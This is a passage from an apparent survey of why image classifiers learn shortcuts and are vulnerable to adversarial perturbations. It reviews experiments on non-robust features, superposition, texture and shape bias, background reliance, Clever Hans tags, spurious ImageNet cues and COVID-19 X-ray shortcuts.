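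*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unperturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, so that it still made many mistakes. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training pictures that the first network got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these meaningless labels, recognised 91.04% of real digits.

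Wallace concludes that the second network in such experiments partly copies the first, which is known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the copying must involve features. Their experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the second network cannot simply recover the first one's weights. For example, if a half-trained network labels a horse on grass a "frog" because the picture is green, a new network can learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true.

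That reply answers the objection insofar as it questions whether useful features exist, because a copy of the first network can do well on new photographs only if the rule it copies works on them. But Wallace's experiment also shows that wrong labels do not by themselves prove that the useful cues are invisible, since green grass is visible. The conclusion that they are invisible also depends on the perturbations being small and on the visible cues pointing to a different label, as they do in the shifted version.

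### Perturbations that teach a network nothing useful

Perturbations need not contain any useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some that fooled one network and almost no others. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting points. For a picture $x$ with true label $y$ and target label $t$, he looked for a small change that lowered

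$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is the network under attack and $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ are the others. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target label, and the second keeps the others on the true one.

With a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel value, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones, which succeeded 99.6% of the time. But they made a freshly trained network give the target label in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The table compares his networks with those of Ilyas and colleagues, showing how often each gave the true label of an ordinary test picture and how often it gave the next label, as the visible content of the training pictures had taught it to do:

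| Perturbations in the training pictures | True label | Next label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, made with a standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, made with a stable network | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary, limit per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary, limit on total length | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit per pixel value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
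| Nakkiran, non-transferring, limit on total length | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new networks learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures from the non-transferring perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist, since they never claimed that useful features cause all instability. They also see the result as support for their view, because the perturbations that do not transfer are the ones the new networks learned nothing useful from. The result also serves as a control experiment. If relabelling pictures that fool the first network were enough to pass on its knowledge, Nakkiran's pictures should have passed it on too.

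The control is imperfect because the second term in Nakkiran's formula may add faint evidence for the true class. A dog image labelled "frog" might then contain more dog features than before, some of them invisible, which would make the shifted rule easier to learn. However, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random labels, where extra dog features would not favour any particular wrong answer. Their network scored 11.3%, close to chance.

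The third row of the table is a problem for a different claim, made by Engstrom and colleagues, that their networks learned more from the non-robust features than from the visible ones. That is true of their own experiment, but Nakkiran's network followed the visible content more often when the perturbations were ordinary and the change to each pixel value was limited. Which kind of feature influences a network more seems to depend on details such as the network's design and the size and type of the perturbation.

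Nakkiran also points out a security risk. In the shifted experiment, dogs perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog" teach a network to recognise ordinary dogs correctly. Renaming every class does not affect the training, so moving each label back by one class should shift the network's answers back by one too. The same pictures, now correctly labelled "dog", should therefore teach a network to call ordinary dogs "deer", the class before "dog". Someone who can make invisible changes to all the training pictures could spoil a classifier without changing any labels.

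### Instability without a fragile cue

Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile cue. Every picture is either all black or all white, apart from slight random noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost all test pictures.

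This effect requires both kinds of noise. To fit a white picture labelled "black", the network has to tell it apart from other white pictures, and it can do so only by using the pixel noise. It therefore has to respond sharply to tiny differences. After one pass through the data, the network had not yet memorised the wrong labels and was still stable.

The network's rule is not even a false structure, because it mislabels some of the training pictures. So instability can come from memorising errors, and an unstable network has not necessarily found a predictive pattern that people overlook.

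Crawford and colleagues used their comparison with four similar networks to estimate how often ordinary attacks exploit a quirk of the attacked network. The table shows the share of successful perturbations that shifted the other networks' average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes:

| Largest change per pixel value, in brightness steps | Share that hardly affected the other networks |
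|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Quirks and non-robust features also respond differently to a change in training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the error. It reduced the share in the first row from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest perturbation that changed the shared features stayed at an average size of 0.38, compared with 1.61 in adversarially trained networks. The method appears to remove quirks but leave non-robust features, which is good evidence that instability has at least two causes.

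### What counts as a feature of the photographs?

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every set of pictures has such features, and because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all natural pictures. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows how to construct a non-robust feature by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one.

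Suppose $x_1$ always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_2$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature $(x_1 + 100x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of 0.71, all of which comes from $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ by 0.02 shifts the feature by 1.41, enough to reverse its correlation with the label. The feature therefore meets the definition of useful and non-robust, even though $x_2$, the part that makes it fragile, does not predict the label.

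Such mixtures cannot explain the experiment with shifted labels. A small perturbation would change only $x_2$, while $x_1$ would still show the old class. A new network would therefore link $x_1$ to the wrong label, and $x_2$ would not help it on ordinary pictures. The experiment is better evidence for invisible predictive patterns than the definition alone would suggest.

Goh's other construction is probably closer to what networks learn. When he compared trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, he found no single basic linear feature that was both useful and fragile, but the sum of many weak, fragile features was both. This resembles the averaged rule that Min and Vidal proposed. If Goh is right, there may be no single hidden pattern to identify.

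Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, proposed a stricter test, in which a feature counts as real only if it is useful under several kinds of training. They used ordinary training with labels and three methods that learn without labels. One learns to match different versions of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes noise. They trained networks with each method on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then used the labels to train a simple linear classifier on top. To compare the methods, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy with ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

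Part of this gap may come from how the pictures were built. A picture rebuilt from non-robust features still looks like the random picture it started from. Training without labels does little to make a network record a faint pattern instead of the visible object, so the linear classifier may fail to detect the pattern even if it is present and predictive.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it starts from random noise, which contains no visible objects. Li and colleagues made non-robust pictures with a network that had learned to match versions of the same picture. A new network trained the same way on these pictures reached 60.02% accuracy, but one trained with labels reached only 18.71%. Perturbations also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the networks had the same design.

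So the invisible cues that a network learns depend heavily on how it is trained. That limits what "features of the data" can mean, but it does not explain away the 43.7%. For a classifier trained with labels, a cue matters if it predicts the labels of new photographs, even if other training methods would not find it. Relying on such a cue could be a mistake or only a difference from human vision, but that is a separate question.

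### Superposition

A more recent explanation attributes instability to the way a network stores features. A layer with $n$ units can store at most $n$ features in directions that are all at right angles to one another. It can store more if the directions overlap slightly, which works well as long as only a few features are active at a time. Researchers call this superposition. Its drawback is interference, since activating one feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

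An attacker can exploit these overlaps by activating many features slightly. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "frog" feature by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "frog", but activating all 100 by 0.1 each adds 1. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is a major cause of instability and possibly the main one. It would also explain why perturbations look like noise, because they activate many otherwise unrelated features that overlap with the target.

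They tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. The relationship had exceptions: vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and some networks were more stable than their degree of superposition would predict.

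The evidence is less direct for a real classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because nobody knows how to measure or control superposition there. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders described adversarially trained networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. In the last block of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the instability is due to superposition.

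If Gorton and Lewis are right, a network could use only sensible features and still be unstable because of how it stores them, so the photographs would not have to contain any invisible cues. The relabelling experiment, in which a new network learns about ordinary frogs from perturbations made for another network, is hard to explain this way. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. For a new network to learn from these, its own features would presumably have to overlap in a similar way, or the perturbations would have to contain faint versions of the features themselves. None of their experiments involves relabelled pictures, so they do not test this.

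### Medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. Networks trained only on perturbed and relabelled images did better than chance on all five. They scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

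Mouton and colleagues go too far in attributing this accuracy to non-robust features alone. They chose the new labels at random, and Goh's results show that visible cues can leak into such data. Repeating the test on the tissue slides with shifted labels instead of random ones would show how much of the 59.24% accuracy remains.

They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. The images were either unchanged or corrupted by blur, noise, different contrast, JPEG compression and similar effects:

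| Images | Ordinary network, unchanged | Adversarially trained, unchanged | Ordinary network, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Eye scans (OctMNIST) | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

These networks behave as if they were using shortcuts. The ordinary networks rely on features that work well under the original conditions and fail when the images change, even though nobody chose the changes to mislead them. The comparison doesn't prove that non-robust features cause these failures, because adversarial training affects more than the choice of features. The pneumonia X-rays were an exception, because the network trained on relabelled images still did well on corrupted ones.

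### Fine detail and camera traces

All the relabelling experiments need a first network to make the perturbations, so it is debatable what the second network copies. Filtering the pictures avoids this problem because it doesn't use a neural network or change any labels. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form the finest detail. A filter can remove one range of frequencies and keep the rest.

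Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed in a comment in *Distill* that networks can learn to classify pictures from the high frequencies (the fine detail) alone, although what remains looks meaningless to people. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as further evidence that networks can use patterns people cannot interpret. In Goh's comparison of trucks and frogs, the high-frequency features were both less useful and less robust than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that each of these patterns is weak and that a network would have to combine many of them. Success with filtered pictures also does not show how much a network relies on fine detail when it has the whole picture. A suppression test can measure this by training a network on complete pictures and then removing the fine detail from the test pictures.

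A photograph also contains traces of how it was taken and processed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces in 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. One was CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions. Without changing the encoders, Ramos and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers to predict from these numbers how a picture had been processed. With the best encoders among CLIP and similar ones, the classifiers identified which of six JPEG compression levels had been used with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would give about 17%.

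The camera left weaker traces. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph and used different photographers for training and testing, to keep the classifiers from guessing the camera from the subject. From the remaining border, the classifiers could identify the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every encoder of CLIP's type, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time.

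These traces can affect what a system recognises. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used the encoders to match each picture with the other one of the same subject. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the match. When they came from the same type of camera as the search picture instead, one of these encoders succeeded less than 85% of the time. Apparently, pictures of two different scenes could seem more alike than two pictures of the same scene if they came from the same type of camera.

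Ramos and colleagues also tested label prediction by giving each test picture the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a training set. They compressed training pictures of the correct class differently from the test picture, and all other training pictures the same way. Accuracy fell considerably for some encoders, particularly CLIP-type ones. Encoders trained without labels on heavily altered pictures were affected least. When they trained a CLIP-type encoder with such alterations, it also encoded less information about processing, so encoders do not inevitably use these traces.

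Compression traces are real, predictable patterns that people often cannot see, and researchers can reveal them without attacking a network. Ramos and colleagues did not test whether small adversarial perturbations can reverse the traces, so it is unclear whether they are non-robust features in the strict sense. The traces do little harm unless they correlate with the labels. When the researchers assigned compression levels to the training pictures at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all the pictures had the same level. Compression could correlate with the labels by accident if all the pictures of one class came from a single website, and a random split would preserve that correlation in both the training and test sets.

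## Which visible cues do classifiers use in place of the object?

Many of the cues classifiers use are easy to see, unlike compression traces and faint perturbations. Examples include the pattern of an animal's coat, the grass behind it and a caption in the corner of the photograph. Researchers can test a visible cue by removing it, or pasting it into another picture, and checking whether the classifier's label changes. They have debated texture longer than any other visible cue.

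### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the view, common at the time, that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by shape, as people do. The study made images in which shape and texture conflicted, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 other pictures of things like elephant skin or many bottles side by side. All four networks tested had labelled every one of these source pictures correctly.

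People saw each of the 1,280 mixed pictures for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
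| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference for texture depends on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

They also tested networks that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate distant parts. With patches 9 pixels wide, such a network had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on repainted pictures, the figure was only 10.0%. Small surface patterns are therefore often enough to identify the object in an ordinary photograph, so a network has little need to learn the object's outline.

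### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) objects to the conflict test. Style transfer copies colours and bits of contour along with the texture, and it spreads the texture over the whole picture while the shape fills only part of it. The icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards answering by shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice shows which cue stands out more, but a network may not need that cue to recognise an ordinary picture.

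They used a suppression test instead, weakening one cue at a time. It had 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the overall outline, or global shape. A 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as heads and wheels, which they call local shape. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges weakens texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

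| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

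Disrupting local shape reduced performance by far the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance.

Shuffling also leaves a grid of artificial edges, which causes part of the accuracy loss. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the same grid lines on unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 6.9% with shuffling. The lines therefore account for about half of its loss, although they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91.1% with the lines and 34.7% with shuffling, so the lines account for much less of its loss.

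The results also conflict less with the older ones than the two titles imply. Smoothing the texture reduced people's accuracy by 2.1% and the basic ResNet-50's by 20.5%. Disrupting the global shape by shuffling reduced that network's accuracy slightly less, by 16.8%. These figures do not contradict the earlier claim by Geirhos and colleagues that texture matters more than global shape.

Much of the dispute is about structure between texture and overall shape, such as an eye or the rim of a wheel. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape.

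### How both tests can be right

The conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues determines the classification, and the suppression test measures how much accuracy drops when a cue is removed and no conflicting cue is added. Suppose a network gives a cat's fur 3 points of evidence for "cat" and its shape 2 points. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. If a filter removes the fur's texture and puts nothing in its place, "cat" still wins by 2 to 0. This network classifies by texture in every conflict but loses no accuracy when texture is removed.

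The tests disagree if each is used to measure which cue matters more for ordinary recognition. A suppression test can measure this only if it damages both cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while their smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture information.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from a neural network, and calculated how far apart the 16 categories lay compared with the spread within each category. If $J$ is this ratio, the damage done by an alteration is

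$$\text{damage} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

Blurring the pictures weakened their texture, and warping them weakened their shape. The damage from each is the fraction by which the ratio falls, so a fall from 4 to 3 is a damage of 0.25. When blurring and warping did about equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

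This reversal may come more from the new alterations than from the matching. At the settings Jiang and colleagues used before matching the damage, four of the five networks already lost more from blurring than from warping. Blurring weakens edges as well as texture. The damage scale is also imperfect because it uses up to 512 measurements per picture but only 800 pictures, so some of the separation between categories is probably accidental and would disappear under almost any alteration.

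Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict test and found that many of its mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes were available, convolutional networks gave the shape's label for only 4% of the pictures and the texture's label for 21%. When only a preselected set of classes counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either shape or texture, the share matching shape was 16% by the first method and 40% by the second, so it depends heavily on which answers the experimenters allow.

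Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new pictures from categories that people can easily recognise by shape, such as clocks, or by texture, such as strawberries. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. But they had chosen the new shape and texture cues to be about equally recognisable, to networks as well as people, which makes a result near 0.5 more likely.

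Older convolutional networks clearly depend on texture more than people do. Researchers don't yet know whether these networks depend more on texture than on shape, because nobody has found a convincing way to measure both on the same scale.

Training with language seems to make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tested networks on small ImageNet pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, and found that standard networks mostly followed texture, while language-guided ones relied on it much less. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether simple classifiers could separate objects from their backgrounds using the internal activity of recent networks. For several networks, the classifiers did just as well when textures were randomised. The internal activity of those networks therefore contains information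 about shape, though this doesn't prove that the networks use it to choose a label.

A texture rule that fits the whole training set would still be a false structure, because it mislabels a cat with elephant skin. Style-transfer tests do not show that the rule is unstable, because they repaint the entire picture.

### Medical and satellite pictures

The order of importance of these cues depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five medical and five satellite data sets. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the medical ones depended more on colour and the satellite ones more on texture, and both depended less on local shape.

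Relying on texture makes sense for satellite pictures, because fields and residential areas look like repeated patterns and often have no typical outline. Colour can also be a legitimate cue in medical images such as stained tissue. Among the medical images, smoothing the texture moderately reduced accuracy on tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for skin lesions and eye scans. Removing colour could not affect results on the chest X-rays, which were already grey.

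Even within ImageNet, reliance on local shape varies by class. Disrupting local shape hurt classification more than smoothing texture did in 88% of the classes, but zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls were among those that depended unusually little on local shape. "Texture bias" or "shape bias" therefore partly describes the pictures a network learned from.

### Backgrounds

An object's surroundings often indicate its label. Fish, for example, are usually in water. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from backgrounds in ImageNet photographs of nine broad classes, including dogs, insects and vehicles. Networks trained only on the backgrounds correctly labelled about 40% to 50% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

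To see whether networks use the background when the object is visible too, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from a picture of the same class, and in the other it came from a random class. The results for two ResNet-50 networks were:

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
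| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |

The middle row controls for the effects of cutting and pasting. The ImageNet network lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy even when the new background suited the object, and only another 6 when the background came from a random class. Without the control, backgrounds would have seemed more than three times as important to this network. Across all networks, the gap between the last two rows was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes.

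Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network predict the background's class. A single insect background made a network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, and the table better shows the average effect.

Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the originals. More accurate networks also tended to be more robust to changed backgrounds, even though they were better at extracting information from backgrounds.

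Backgrounds still affect the accuracy of current networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on objects pasted into 1,137 scenes. They ranked the pairings by how closely ten trained classifiers associated the object's class with the class the scene came from. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, and every network showed the decline. The decline also appeared in CLIP, so learning from captions does not remove the effect.

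The decline depends on this way of measuring distance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the pairings by word meaning or by a dictionary-like tree of categories, accuracy followed different curves. In some scenes, mostly of human surroundings, recognition became easier as the object became less related to the scene. Networks seem to respond to what usually looks alike or appears together in their training pictures, and this only loosely matches what people would find strange.

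With the objects removed, six representative networks still predicted the missing object's exact class 13.3% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. This figure may be slightly too high because Bersch and colleagues filled the holes with a neural network, which might have learned, for example, that a gap on a flower usually contains an insect. Xiao and colleagues had avoided using one for this reason.

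Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of its mistakes, many of the patches indicated the correct object even though the final label was wrong. Re-ranking the answers with information from the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. The network had evidently detected those objects, but the background interfered with how it combined the evidence.

A rule that adds up evidence from the object and its background can fit every training picture and still fail on a dog in an unusual place, in which case it is a false structure. The background alone is not one here, because a rule that used only the background would mislabel many of the training pictures. A network can fail on unusual backgrounds and still be stable, because replacing the background changes a large part of the picture.

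### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known case of a misleading caption involves a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared it with a deep neural network. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses very well.

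The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. The neural network's most relevant pixels were on the horse and rider, but many of the Fisher vector classifier's were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags distinguished the horse pictures from the others.

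Heatmaps like these only suggest an explanation, so Lapuschkin and colleagues altered the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

The classifier must use more than the tag to recognise horses, because about four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. It also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles used in show jumping. A false structure that would fit is "horse if there is a tag or if it looks like a horse", which is similar to the combined rule that networks could learn from coloured squares on some of the dog pictures. The horse rule labels every training picture correctly as long as the tag appears only with horses. The tag covers few pixels, so a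 small edit can change the label, but the edit is as visible as the blue line on the fire trucks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the neural network's heatmaps automatically and found that it relied on the borders of some aeroplane pictures, which they had missed when inspecting the heatmaps by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

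Such cases are known as Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. They also occur in networks trained without labels, where *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found them widespread. This matters because other programs often build on such networks.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus

To learn how common such cues are beyond a single tag, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (*Spurious Features Everywhere*, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone makes a network assign a class's label to an image that lacks the object.

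They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because altering a picture to raise such a network's score usually produces something people can recognise. For each class, they split the network's score into components that varied across training pictures. They then changed a plain grey picture to strengthen one component at a time. For "hummingbird", one of the resulting pictures showed a bird feeder and no bird.

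A person examined the ten most promising components of each class, along with the training pictures that activated them most. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. The count depends on the criteria, and an earlier search with looser ones found 630 features in 357 classes but did not test whether each was harmful.

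Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four networks, three of them with standard training, labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". Because the same cues misled different networks, the researchers blame the training set more than any particular network. About 15% of the hummingbird training pictures clearly showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

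For 100 of the features, they assembled 75 photographs each into a test called Spurious ImageNet. A network's score is an AUC, as for the joined pictures, and is 1 if the network always finds a class more likely for real examples, such as hummingbirds, than for pictures with only the cue, such as feeders. They also tried a repair that needs no retraining. If $f_k$ is the network's original score for class $k$, and $\alpha_l$ is the contribution of a spurious component $l$ from the set $S_k$ found for that class, the repaired score is

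$$f_k^{\text{new}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}.$$

The repair removes any support that the spurious components give to the class. The table shows the scores before and after it:

| Network | Training pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
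| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The repair lowered the first network's ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, and the other networks' by at most 0.1. Some of the first network's new errors were on pictures where cropping had removed the object, so its earlier correct answers on those pictures had depended on the surroundings. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet helped, probably in part because that dataset has separate classes for things like bird feeders and flags.

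The researchers included only pictures that at least two of their four networks had already mislabelled, so these scores do not show how often a network mislabels an ordinary picture of a feeder. They also used the adversarially trained ResNet-50 to find most of the candidate pictures, which may partly explain why it scored worst.

The definition of a false structure fits some of these mistakes better than others. Like the static shown to AlexNet, a feeder without a bird has no correct label among the 1,000 classes. But "bee" is a class, and the networks labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. They also often labelled fountains with a jet of water as fireboats. In these cases the rule clearly gives the wrong label, so it is a false structure if it also fits the training set. Such a rule can be stable, since a feeder or a jet of water is a large, visible object.

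### Chest X-rays for COVID-19

During the pandemic, many researchers reported that networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on differences between the X-rays other than signs of the disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. They traced the problem to how people had gathered the training data. If the positive X-rays come from one group of hospitals and the negative ones from another, anything that identifies the hospital or its equipment also predicts the diagnosis.

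*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes how DeGrave and colleagues examined the networks with explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of a picture influenced the answer, and generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial pictures. They also warn that a good result at another hospital does not prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease. If both hospitals write similar notes on the X-rays of their sickest patients, for instance, a network that relies on those notes will do well at both.

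*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists the patient's position, along with written annotations, as a known shortcut. It also points out that more data does not necessarily help. More pictures from the same two groups of hospitals would only repeat the link between hospital and diagnosis.

Later work suggests that careful data collection can avoid at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect differences in sharpness and contrast. These networks could tell positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an openly available data set assembled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. This result describes the data and doesn't show which cues any particular classifier uses.

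Cropping an X-ray to the lungs removes annotations at the edge, but not differences in contrast, which affect the whole picture. The paper on lung segmentation describes one such study, in which a network's heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, yet the choice of data sets still biased the results. A heatmap can show that a network responds to the lungs, but not whether it responds to the disease or to the contrast.

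Of the four findings, this one is closest to the original fire-truck example. If every positive training picture comes from one hospital and every negative one from another, the rule "pictures from the first hospital are positive" labels the whole training set correctly. It mislabels a healthy patient at the first hospital, so it is a full false structure.

Whether a tiny change would break such a rule depends on how the network recognises the source. Removing a written note is a visible edit, but a cue such as a slight difference in contrast could be as fragile as the planted brightness difference in the stripes experiment, and a change too small to notice might reverse the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues looked for shortcuts, not for the smallest change that would alter the label, so a network's failure at a new hospital does not show whether tiny changes would also alter its diagnoses.

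## How can one tell which pattern a network has learned?

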